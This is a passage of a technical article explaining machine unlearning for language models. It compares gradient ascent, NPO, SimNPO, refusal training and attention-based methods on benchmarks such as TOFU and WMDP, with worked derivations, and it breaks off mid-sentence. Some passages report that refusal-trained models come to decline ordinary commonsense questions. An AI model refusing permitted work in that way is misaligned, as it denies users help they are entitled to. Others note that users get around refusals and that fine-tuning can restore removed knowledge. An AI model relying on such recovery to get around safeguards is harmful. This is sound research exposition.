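# Unlearning facts in language models by changing attention, compared with gradient-ascent and preference-based unlearning

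## Unlearning, attention and how a model recalls a fact

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, that knowledge may be facts about a private person, the contents of a book, or technical details that would help someone build a weapon. Such a model writes text by predicting one token (a word or word piece) after another, and the older unlearning methods directly lower the probability of the unwanted text. Gradient ascent (GA) raises the model's error on that text, and negative preference optimization (NPO) does much the same but pushes less as the text becomes improbable. Newer methods, including Attention Shifting (AS), from 2025, and Attention Smoothing Unlearning (ASU), from 2026, work through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next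 prediction. All of these methods adjust the model by gradient descent on a loss, a number that training makes smaller, but they differ in what the loss measures.

### Why remove a fact, and why not retrain

Language models can repeat their training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that an outsider can extract gigabytes of it by querying open models such as Pythia and closed ones such as ChatGPT. Some of that text concerns private people, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person demand the erasure of their data. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) take as their typical case a person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would prefer that a chatbot not answer questions about them. Maini and colleagues doubt that forgetting a president or a pop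 star has a clear meaning, since such people appear throughout the training text.

Copyright is another motive for unlearning, and Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, cite lawsuits against GitHub and OpenAI. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, are concerned that models could help people carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Developers already train models to refuse such requests, but users find ways around the refusals. Li and colleagues argue that a model without the knowledge couldn't help even then, but this holds only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

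Deleting the text and retraining the model from scratch removes the text's influence completely. Lee and colleagues call this exact unlearning and consider that it requires too much computation to be practical, especially when requests keep arriving. In their example, Alice requests erasure under the GDPR and Bob does the same 31 days later. The developer has 30 days to meet each request, so it cannot wait and serve both with one retraining. The alternative is approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained model. Maini and colleagues argue that the work this takes should grow only in proportion to the amount of text to forget.

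The examples whose content the model should stop recalling make up the forget set. The retain set holds examples that developers use, in training or in testing, to keep the model's other knowledge intact. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, write the task as one minimisation over the model's weights θ:

λ · L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

The first term rewards forgetting, the second (the retain loss) keeps behaviour on the retain set close to what it was, and λ sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in L_forget. GA and NPO compute it from the probability of the forget-set answers, while AS computes it from the attention weights. ASU also uses the output probabilities, but compares them with those of a copy of the model with flatter attention.

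Of the knowledge that a model should keep, unlearning is most likely to damage neighbouring knowledge, meaning facts similar in form or subject to the forgotten ones. If a model must forget where one author was born, the birthplaces of other authors are neighbours. Maini and colleagues tried four baseline methods and found none of them effective, because lowering performance on the forget set also lowered it on the retain set.

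### Four benchmarks

Maini and colleagues built TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) from 200 invented authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs written by GPT-4. A developer fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning, so a second model that was never trained on the forgotten authors gives an exact standard of comparison. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed of the field.

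MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) tests unlearning on real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures whether the model still repeats the text verbatim, retains knowledge of its content, shows signs of having been trained on it, and remains useful. It also measures how well the method handles large unlearning requests and a series of requests.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of several thousand multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions test knowledge close to the dangerous material because publishing that material would be hazardous.

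The Training Data Extraction Challenge (TDEC) gives a model 50 tokens of its own training text and checks whether it produces the next 50. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced AS, describes this text as noisy web data containing code, URLs and email, very different from TOFU's tidy sentences.

### Evelyn Desmet

Tan and colleagues illustrate their method with one of TOFU's invented authors. The question is "Where was author Evelyn Desmet born?" and the model's answer before unlearning is "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels, Belgium." With the clearest fact-bearing tokens in bold, the pair looks like this:

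> Where was author **Evelyn Desmet** born?
>
> **Evelyn Desmet** was born in **Brussels**, **Belgium**.

A fact-bearing token, such as a name, place or date, states or cues a fact. Function tokens such as "was" and "in" serve only the grammar. "Born" and "author" are harder to classify. Neither is specific to Desmet, but "born" cues which of her facts the answer should contain, and a rule that marks all nouns and verbs would include both.

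The distinction is measurable in the model. Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the words of TOFU answers into factual and function tokens, then gradually flattened the model's attention. The model's error rose far more steeply on factual tokens than on function tokens. This suggests that grammar needs less precise attention than facts do, and attention-based methods rely on that difference to keep sentences fluent.

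Both terms are in bold, but "Evelyn Desmet" is in the question and acts as a cue, while "Brussels" appears only in the answer.

### Attention, step by step

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the output of attention and the output of a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) to the vector at every position. The feed-forward network processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything the model computes at the position of "Desmet" can influence predictions at later positions only through attention.

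Within a layer, attention runs in several parallel units called heads. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. The query stands for what the position is looking for, the key for what a position has to offer, and the value for what it passes on if chosen. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each position j up to and including i, and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key; the division keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. Later positions get a score of minus infinity, because the model must not look ahead. The softmax function then turns the scores sᵢⱼ into attention weights:

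aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The result for position i is the average of the values, each counted according to its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

and row i of the softmax matrix holds the weights that position i gives to all the others. The layer sums the contributions of its heads, and each head, having its own matrices, computes its own weights.

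Every row of attention weights sums to 1, because the softmax divides each entry by the total of its row. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has written "Evelyn Desmet was born in" and one head, at the position of "in", gives the score 3 to "Desmet", 2 to "born" and 0 to "was" and "in" (ignoring "Evelyn" for simplicity). The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4, 1 and 1, so the weights are roughly 0.68, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03. Blocking "Desmet" completely raises the weight on "born" to about 0.79 and the weights on "was" and "in" to about 0.11 each. Weight taken from one token goes to the others, so an unlearning method that suppresses attention to some tokens also increases attention to the rest.

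### Where the fact sits and how it travels

The usual account of factual recall goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". Then they ran each prompt again with noise added to the subject's vectors, which damaged the prediction. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

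Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the feed-forward contributions at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. They proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve what the model has memorised about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the experiment on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, and finds that the gap between the effects of cutting off the feed-forward networks and cutting off attention is largest in layers 3 to 10.

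Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested how attention carries information from the subject to the last position. They set chosen attention scores to minus infinity so that the last position could not attend to the subject. They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time because information can bypass a single blocked layer. In the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. They also tested what adds related words to the subject's vector. Cancelling early feed-forward updates in GPT-2 removed about 88% of that effect, while cancelling attention updates removed less than 30%.

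In rough outline, early attention would gather the pieces of Evelyn Desmet's name into its last token. Feed-forward layers would then add information about her stored in the weights to that token's vector, including Brussels and the dystopian novels she writes. The request for a birthplace would reach the position that predicts the answer, and attention heads in the upper layers would extract the birthplace from the subject's vector. This last step involves selection, since Geva and colleagues found that the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th, on average, among the words they could read from the subject's vector before a head brought it to the top.

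To a first approximation, feed-forward layers store facts and attention retrieves them, but Geva and colleagues also found facts stored in attention heads. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, some head's parameters encoded the link between subject and attribute. Those links sit in the matrices that produce and transform the values, which determine what a head passes on, while the queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to. A method that changed only which tokens heads attend to would therefore leave these facts in place, along with those in the feed-forward layers.

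More recent work suggests that recall is more complicated. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which multiple mechanisms contribute additively to recall. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B can give the right attribute. For most facts they needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and they usually found at least one other set that also sufficed. These alternative paths through the layers were longer and deeper than the one the model normally uses. An unlearning method could therefore block the usual path to a fact but leave another usable.

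*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) suggests another difficulty for attention-based unlearning. It describes feed-forward layers constructed by formula to store facts, with attention supplying the query. Because attention's queries are noisy, the construction tolerates some error in them. If trained models have a similar tolerance, a slightly weakened query may still retrieve the whole fact, so an attention-based method would have to weaken the query considerably.

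### Forming the answer and reading it out

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (September 2026) intervened at a different point in the process. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and a second copy on only the retain set, which omits 5% of the authors. They then ran both copies on questions about the omitted authors. At one layer, they replaced the second copy's vector at the last position with the first copy's, and let the second copy finish the computation.

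The retain-only model scored 0.61 on the forget set by itself and 1.00 with the grafted vector. The remaining 0.39 comes from tokens that require knowing the fact. The model could predict the other tokens even though it was never trained on these authors, because the score counts each token separately, with the correct beginning of the answer already in place. It can copy the name from the question, guess "was born in", and very likely guess "Belgium" after "Brussels".

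A graft at the last layer is almost guaranteed to succeed because little computation remains after it. It is more informative that the answer was already settled at an intermediate layer, which varied widely from one token to the next. The model forms the answer up to that layer, then outputs it using general mechanisms that a model without the fact also has. Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning should disrupt the first stage and leave the second intact. They criticise GA and NPO because a loss on output probabilities can change a model's answer while leaving the information recoverable.

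Attention-based methods act on the stage where the model forms its answer. But that stage includes both looking up the fact and carrying it to the last position. The grafting experiment does not separate these two steps, because the vector that Kim and colleagues moved already contained the finished result.

In the Evelyn Desmet example, the question doesn't contain "Brussels", so when the model begins its answer there is no attention weight on that word to reduce. An attention-based method can only weaken the weights on words in the question, chiefly her name. This can disrupt the lookup in the early layers or stop its result from reaching the last position, and in both cases the model fails to answer. Neither requires changing the feed-forward weights that link Desmet with Brussels, so the association may survive even if the usual question no longer retrieves it.

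Whether this is enough depends on who asked for the removal. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop telling strangers where she was born may be satisfied if ordinary questions no longer bring it out. Li and colleagues assume a determined attacker in their case for unlearning hazardous knowledge, so blocking ordinary questions would not be enough. Tan and colleagues claim only the weaker result for AS. They call its effect behavioural suppression, allow that traces may remain in the model's internal representations, and warn that fine-tuning on the forgotten data can restore the knowledge.

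## Forgetting by gradient ascent and by preference losses

The losses of GA, NPO and related methods depend only on output probabilities, so gradient descent changes any weights that affect those probabilities, in both attention and feed-forward layers.

### Gradient ascent

GA for language models goes back to Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. A model learns a text by minimising its prediction error, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that text. They kept this error and reversed the direction of training. Writing π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after question x, GA minimises the average over the forget set of

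L_GA = log π(y|x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Minimising this quantity is the same as climbing the ordinary error, hence the name.

Jang and colleagues applied GA to passages from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, using GPT-Neo models and no retain loss. They stopped when the model was no better at predicting the passages' tokens or continuing the passages than it was with text it had never seen. When they removed 32 passages at once from the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the share of correctly predicted tokens fell from 93.4% to 31.0%, while average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks barely changed (52.3% to 51.9%). The damage was greater in the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, whose score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6. Removing 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, but removing them in four successive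 groups of 32 did almost no harm.

Later results for GA are much worse. Jang and colleagues stopped each run as soon as it reached their threshold, and they tested general abilities, whereas TOFU also tests neighbouring knowledge.

### Why the model collapses

The trouble is visible in the gradient. A model computes a score, or logit, z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these into probabilities, p_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u). For the target token y this gives log p_y = z_y − log Σᵤ exp(z_u), and differentiating yields

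∂ log p_y / ∂z_y = 1 − p_y

∂ log p_y / ∂z_v = −p_v for every other token v

GA steps against this gradient, lowering the target's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y. This factor is 0.1 when "Brussels" has a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 once the probability has fallen to 0.01. Ordinary training uses the same factor with the opposite sign, so the factor shrinks as the right token's probability approaches 1, and learning slows to a halt. Under GA the factor grows as the token is forgotten and then stays close to 1. The loss, log p_y, also has no minimum. It is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −13.8 at one in a million, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

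Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write the gradient for each token as (1/p)∇p and attribute excessive unlearning to the factor 1/p. However, ∇p shrinks as 1/p grows, since ∂p/∂z = p(1 − p), and the product is again 1 − p. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, likewise find that this gradient has an upper bound but doesn't vanish. The steps do damage because they don't get smaller. The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is consistent with this explanation. They multiply each token's term by p^α, which shrinks the gradient as the token becomes improbable and considerably reduces the harm to other knowledge.

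As the second derivative above shows, GA raises each rival token in proportion to the probability it already has, so the leading alternative gains most. If "Paris" was the runner-up to "Brussels", the model may become confident that Desmet was born in Paris. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) criticises GA because lowering one token doesn't guarantee that the model becomes less certain overall, and proposes spreading probability evenly among the few most likely tokens instead. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that GA can also increase its objective by raising the logits of other tokens without changing the target's logit.

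*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, rejects the usual justification for GA, that it undoes training, because the result of training depends on the path it took. Increasing the error from the trained model doesn't retrace that path, so GA may pass near the model that retraining would have produced, but nothing in the loss makes it stop there.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed this on TOFU in *Negative Preference Optimization* and named it catastrophic collapse. They measured Forget Quality, the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set. The test checks whether the two models' preferences between correct and incorrect answers follow the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test finds no difference, and they count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When they used GA to remove two authors, Forget Quality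 peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically. It falls because a model that gives the right answers almost no probability also differs from one that never saw them. Stopping at the peak would help, but they found no pattern in when the peak occurs.

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that using GA to forget ten invented authors gave a Forget Quality of about two in a billion and reduced model utility from 0.62 to 0.00. Model utility combines scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, so the model had also lost knowledge it was meant to keep.

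### The loss covers the whole answer

GA sums over all the tokens of "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels, Belgium", and its formula does not distinguish "Brussels" from "was". On a memorised answer, the forces on the tokens also start out nearly equal. Before unlearning, Fan and colleagues' model gave the tokens of the forget-set answers an average probability of about 0.99, so 1 − p was close to 0.01 for both names and function tokens.

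Lowering the probability of "was" and "in" removes no information about Desmet. A model trained without text about her would also predict these words, as Kim and colleagues' retain-only model did, so lowering their probability moves the model further from the one that retraining without that text would produce. It also changes weights that the model uses in every other sentence of this kind. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, call such tokens structural and argue that a forget loss on them damages general language ability without helping the model forget. Token-weighted losses therefore penalise only selected tokens.

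### Negative preference optimization

NPO keeps GA's direction and changes the size of its steps. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO compares the trained model π with a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference π_ref:

L_DPO = −(1/β) log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

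Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β is a positive constant. An unlearning request supplies only rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the term for y_w and, with a different constant in front, obtained

L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ( −β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] )

To find the gradient, let r = log(π/π_ref), the log-ratio, which is 0 at the start and becomes negative as the model forgets. Since −log σ(−βr) = log(1 + e^(βr)), the loss is (2/β) log(1 + e^(βr)). Its derivative with respect to r is 2e^(βr)/(1 + e^(βr)), and replacing e^(βr) by (π/π_ref)^β gives

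∇L_NPO = W · ∇log π(y|x), with W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

The factor ∇log π is GA's gradient, so NPO moves the model in the same direction on each example, but with a weight W that shrinks as the example's probability falls. With β = 0.1, W is 1 at the start, about 0.24 when the log-ratio reaches −20, and about 0.013 at −50. For a ten-token answer, a log-ratio of −20 means that each token's probability has dropped on average to about 14% of its original value, and −50 means less than 1%.

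The constant β controls how soon W starts to shrink the gradient. As β approaches 0, both π^β and π_ref^β approach 1, W approaches 1 for any fixed log-ratio, and the gradient becomes that of GA. The loss approaches (2/β) log 2 + r, which is GA's loss plus terms that don't depend on the model being trained.

Unlike GA's loss, NPO's has a lower bound of 0. But it approaches that bound only as π(y|x) goes to zero, so NPO also has no built-in stopping point, though it does slow down. Zhang and colleagues showed this for logistic regression, a simple one-layer classifier, assuming that the examples to forget barely overlap. The distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO. A language model is far from this setting, but the experiments agree with the theory. On TOFU, Forget Quality under NPO rose to a plateau, and only NPO-based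 methods scored above 0.05 when there were ten authors to forget.

The preference loss slows forgetting for a whole answer at once. Yin and colleagues derive the size of the gradient on a single target logit as 2σ(βΣr)(1 − p), where Σr is the sum of the log-ratios of all the tokens in the answer. Once "Brussels" is improbable enough to make this sum very negative, the gradient shrinks for "was" and "in" as well, which protects the grammar. However, it also shrinks for any other fact in the same answer that the model has not yet forgotten.

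Fan and colleagues identify two further weaknesses in NPO. Because W starts at 1 for every example, NPO behaves like GA in the first epoch (one pass through the forget set), when the model loses much of its utility. The comparison with π_ref also assigns weights poorly. When two answers have reached the same probability, the one that the model originally memorised more strongly has the larger π_ref and so gets the smaller weight, although it should be harder to forget. NPO may also keep lowering the probability of answers that were improbable to begin with. Forget Quality differed by answer length, at 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half.

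### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues' alternative, SimNPO, dispenses with the reference model and divides by the length of the answer, |y|:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) log σ( −(β/|y|) log π(y|x) − γ )

They normally set γ, which demands a stricter degree of forgetting, to 0. The derivation is the same as for NPO, with (1/|y|) log π in place of r, and the weight on GA's gradient becomes

W′ = (1/|y|) · 2π^(β/|y|) / (1 + π^(β/|y|))

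The quantity π^(1/|y|) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the brake depends on the answer's current probability, not its starting probability. For a memorised answer, that mean is close to 1, which makes W′ about 1/|y|. SimNPO therefore starts out as roughly GA with smaller steps for longer answers. Much of its benefit may come from dividing the loss by length, since Fan and colleagues found that doing this to GA helps even without the brake. On their ten-author task, SimNPO reached a Forget Quality of 0.99 and a utility of 0.58, compared with 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO.

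*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) judges SimNPO much less favourably. In its experiments, SimNPO's utility fell sharply even with a retain loss, which the paper attributes to the missing reference model. Yet on Llama-3.2-1B with 20 authors to forget, Yin and colleagues found that SimNPO kept far more utility than NPO (0.59 against 0.30). It also forgot less, scoring 0.53 against NPO's 0.30 on their combined forgetting score, where lower is better. The findings probably differ largely because the two groups pushed the forgetting to different extents. In any case, a reference model in the forget loss would be a weak safeguard, because it slows the model's drift from the reference but never pulls it back.

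### Training the model to refuse

GA, NPO and SimNPO specify only what the model should stop giving. Refusal training specifies a replacement. Maini and colleagues wrote 100 variants of "I do not know the answer" and paired them with the forget-set questions. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call the simplest version IDK fine-tuning. It minimises the ordinary error on a randomly chosen refusal:

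L_IDK = −log π(y_refusal|x)

Training the model to refuse requires replacement answers but no reference model. The gradient on the logits is the same as in normal training. Its size is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the refusal, so it shrinks as the refusal becomes certain, and the loss itself does not cause divergence.

The other version uses the full DPO loss, with a refusal as y_w and the forget-set answer as y_l. It needs both the replacement answers and the reference model. Its gradient is

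∇L_DPO = σ(β(r_l − r_w)) · [∇log π(y_l|x) − ∇log π(y_w|x)]

where r_l and r_w are the log-ratios of the two answers. Training lowers the old answer and raises the refusal, with a shared weight that starts at ½ and shrinks as the refusal gains ground.

Training can reduce either loss by changing how the reply begins. If the model opens with "I" instead of "Evelyn", it will probably go on to refuse. The IDK loss has no term for what follows "Evelyn Desmet was born in", so "Brussels" may still be the most likely continuation. DPO does have such a term, but that term's weight shrinks as the refusal becomes more probable.

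In practice, the more conspicuous failure is that the model refuses too much. TOFU's questions about different authors resemble one another, and a model can satisfy the loss by learning to refuse questions of that general form. Zhang and colleagues saw models trained in either way decline even commonsense questions. Zare Zade and colleagues found that DPO with a retain loss left utility at 75.7%, almost exactly the original model's score, when there were two authors to forget, but at 0 when there were ten. IDK fine-tuning also fell to 0 on ten authors, from 67% on two. Their utility score is a harmonic mean, which a single zero reduces to zero, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the model had lost every ability. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the usual retain losses are too weak to prevent this excessive refusal, and they add a term to preserve the original answers to retained questions.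 Zare Zade and colleagues found that IDK fine-tuning with that term kept a utility of 75% on the ten-author task.

### Two retain losses

Developers seldom use any of these forget losses alone. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026), for example, pairs each of GA, NPO and SimNPO with a retain loss.

The simplest retain loss is cross-entropy, the ordinary training error on retain-set answers, −log π(y|x). GA combined with it goes by the name of gradient difference, or GradDiff. The other common choice is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the original and the current model:

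KL(p_original ‖ p_current) = Σᵥ p_original(v) · log[ p_original(v) / p_current(v) ]

The derivative of the KL term with respect to the logit of token v is p_current(v) − p_original(v). For cross-entropy, it is p_current(v) − 1 if v is the correct token and p_current(v) otherwise. Cross-entropy therefore trains the model towards a single correct token at each position, whereas KL trains it to match the original model's whole distribution, including the probability given to synonyms and other ways of continuing the sentence. KL requires the original model's predictions, and its gradient is zero until the current model's predictions differ from them. Wang and colleagues found KL the more promising of the two.

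The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence affects what it penalises. Maini and colleagues and Zare Zade and colleagues use the form above, which mainly penalises lowering the probability of tokens that were likely under the original model. Yuan and colleagues write the reverse, KL(p_current ‖ p_original), which mainly penalises raising the probability of tokens that were unlikely under the original model. Methods labelled "GA with KL" in different papers may therefore differ slightly.

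A retain loss can even improve forgetting, as measured by TOFU's Forget Quality. On the 20-author task, Zhang and colleagues used a retain loss alongside NPO and raised its weight from 0 to 2, which increased both utility and Forget Quality. They suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, much as a model never trained on those authors would. At a weight of 5, Forget Quality was lower than at 2.

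With GA the combination is less reliable. On the ten-author task, Fan and colleagues' GradDiff model kept a utility of 0.56, but its Forget Quality was only about four in a billion. Yuan and colleagues give an example of what such a model may write. Asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, it answered correctly that the tower is in Paris, then repeated the word "work" over and over. This reply would get full marks on a measure that checks only for the right words.

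### Why forgetting and retaining conflict

Both losses act on the same weights. TOFU's retain set includes the birthplaces of other authors, so the retain loss raises the probability of "was born in" after their names while GA lowers it after Desmet's. On the 20-author task, Yin and colleagues found that about 44% of the adjacent word pairs in the forget-set questions and answers also occur in the retain set.

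Wang and colleagues measure this conflict with the G-effect, the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the model's ordinary error on some set of data. A small training step changes that error by roughly minus the step size times the dot product, so a negative value means the step makes the model worse on those data. This is desirable on the forget set and harmful elsewhere. When they applied GA to ten TOFU authors in Llama-2-7B, the G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000. It followed a similar course, on a similar scale, on the data to be retained, so GA was destroying other knowledge about as fast as its target. The effect was strongest in the early layers, which they associate with general knowledge. In principle, a step could hurt the forget set and spare everything else if the error gradients on the two sets differ in direction, but none of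 the existing objectives they examined produced this result.

Yüce and colleagues define a token's retain conflict as the shortfall that remains when a model comes as close as possible to both the best performance on the retain set and the minimum forget loss on that token. The conflict should be small for "Brussels", which few other answers need, and large for "was". The definition requires the forget loss to have a minimum, so it doesn't apply to plain GA.

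A gentler forget loss reduces the damage but leaves the correct answers too probable, according to Yin and colleagues' analysis of 14 unlearning methods on Llama-3 models of three sizes. In each forget-set answer, they took the position where the model was least certain and compared the correct token with the most probable alternative. In a 1B model trained only on the retain set, the correct token was on average about 2% as probable as the alternative. After unlearning, it was between 10% and 87% as probable, depending on the method. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the correct token was more probable relative to the alternative than in the retain-only model. The exception was GradDiff on the largest model, whose general abilities had collapsed.

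Their explanation for NPO is that its push against a forget-set answer weakens as the answer becomes improbable, while the retain loss keeps supporting similar sentences. The model settles where the two balance, and more epochs of the same training wouldn't move that point. For GradDiff, whose push doesn't weaken, they have no such derivation and assume that the retain loss keeps the token probable. The remnant matters because fine-tuning on 20 forget-set examples brought back much of the rest of the forgotten content for every method they evaluated. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also recovered facts after GA and NPO.

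Yin and colleagues' own remedy adds a force that keeps pushing the correct token down until it reaches its level in the retain-only model. Averaged over their experiments, this reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones after such fine-tuning from 0.41 to 0.18. On the 1B model with 20 authors to forget, it also lowered utility, from 0.30 to 0.21 for NPO and from 0.59 to 0.18 for SimNPO.

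## Choosing the fact-bearing tokens

AS weakens attention to only some tokens in each forget-set example, so it needs a rule for deciding which ones carry the fact. Tan and colleagues use one rule for well-formed sentences and another for noisy text.

### Part of speech and entropy

On TOFU, AS uses a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on. It then suppresses attention to content words, such as nouns, names and verbs, and function words gain attention as a result. The selection does not depend on which fact the developer wants to remove, so it includes "author" and "born" as well as "Brussels".

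A tagger is unreliable on TDEC's noisy web text. There Tan and colleagues use the entropy φ of the model's prediction, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. They mask one token of the input, run the model again and compare the two entropies:

I(tᵢ) = φ(P(y|x)) − φ(P(y|x₋ᵢ))

Here x is the full input and x₋ᵢ is the input with token i masked. If masking a token makes the model much less certain, the prediction depended on that token.

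As printed, the formula gives those tokens the lowest scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the entropy is 0.3 for the full question about Desmet and 2.1 with her name masked. Then I = 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8. Masking "was" might raise the entropy only to 0.4, for a score of −0.1. Tan and colleagues write that higher values mean a stronger contribution to certainty, and they select the highest-scoring tokens, which would put "was" ahead of "Desmet". Their conference slides use the same sign. An implementation has to reverse the subtraction or use the absolute value. The two fixes differ only for tokens whose removal makes the model more certain, such as a misleading word. Reversing the subtraction fits the stated meaning better because it ranks such a token last, whereas the absolute value could rank it near the top.

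Even with the right sign, masking one token at a time can underrate a cue that occurs twice. If Desmet appears twice in a passage, masking one mention leaves the other, and the entropy may hardly change.

### How many tokens to suppress

Tan and colleagues also had to set the share of tokens that AS suppresses in each example. They tried four values:

| Tokens suppressed | Change in accuracy, forgotten facts | Change in accuracy, other knowledge | Hallucination rate |
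|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −67.3% | −2.1% | 0.65 |
| 40% | −71.2% | −3.5% | 0.26 |
| 60% | −94.6% | −4.1% | 0.00 |
| 80% | −95.8% | −9.7% | 0.00 |

By default, AS selects 60% of the tokens as "fact-bearing", which makes the label very coarse. The question about Desmet's birthplace and its answer have 13 words in total, so 60% is about eight. Her name (twice), "Brussels" and "Belgium" account for only six, so the selection must also include words like "born" or "author". At 80%, or about ten words, there are too few content words, and AS has to suppress a function token as well. That may be why the damage to other knowledge more than doubles at this setting.

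The coarseness also seems to be necessary. At 20%, AS can't even cover both mentions of her name, and most of the model's answers are hallucinations. Perhaps the remaining words still indicate that the question asks for an author's birthplace, so the model supplies one. When Tan and colleagues vary the strength of suppression, they similarly argue that the model cannot reconstruct an answer without the cues from content words.

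AS performed better on TOFU than on TDEC. The AS paper attributes this to TOFU's clear syntax and describes estimating token importance as a bottleneck on noisy text.

### Selecting tokens in the loss

A developer can also use token selection without changing attention, by multiplying each token's term in the forget loss by a weight between 0 and 1. The tokens to select are then somewhat different, namely the words that the model should stop predicting rather than the cues that AS makes it attend to less.

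Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, sort the words of each answer into unwanted words and general words. In one method, they mask each word in turn and use DistilBERT, a small model trained to fill in blanks, to predict it. Words that DistilBERT predicts correctly count as general, and all others as unwanted. In the other, they ask ChatGPT to list the words that directly answer the question. From "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", ChatGPT picks only the city and country. For Desmet it would presumably pick "Brussels" and "Belgium" and leave out her name, the cue that matters most to AS. ChatGPT's choices were fairly stable when Zhou and colleagues repeated the labelling three times, with any two runs agreeing on 87 to 91% of the words that either had selected.

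They first restricted NPO to the unwanted words. On TOFU's ten-author task with Llama-2-7B, ordinary NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11, and the restricted version still left only 0.21. The model's error on the general words rose even though the loss no longer penalised them, presumably because both kinds of word depend on the same weights. Adding a preservation loss, the ordinary training error on the general words, slowed the decline but didn't stop it. They suspected NPO itself, since training can lower a token's probability by raising the logits of its rivals. Their final method, Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO), therefore compares logits:

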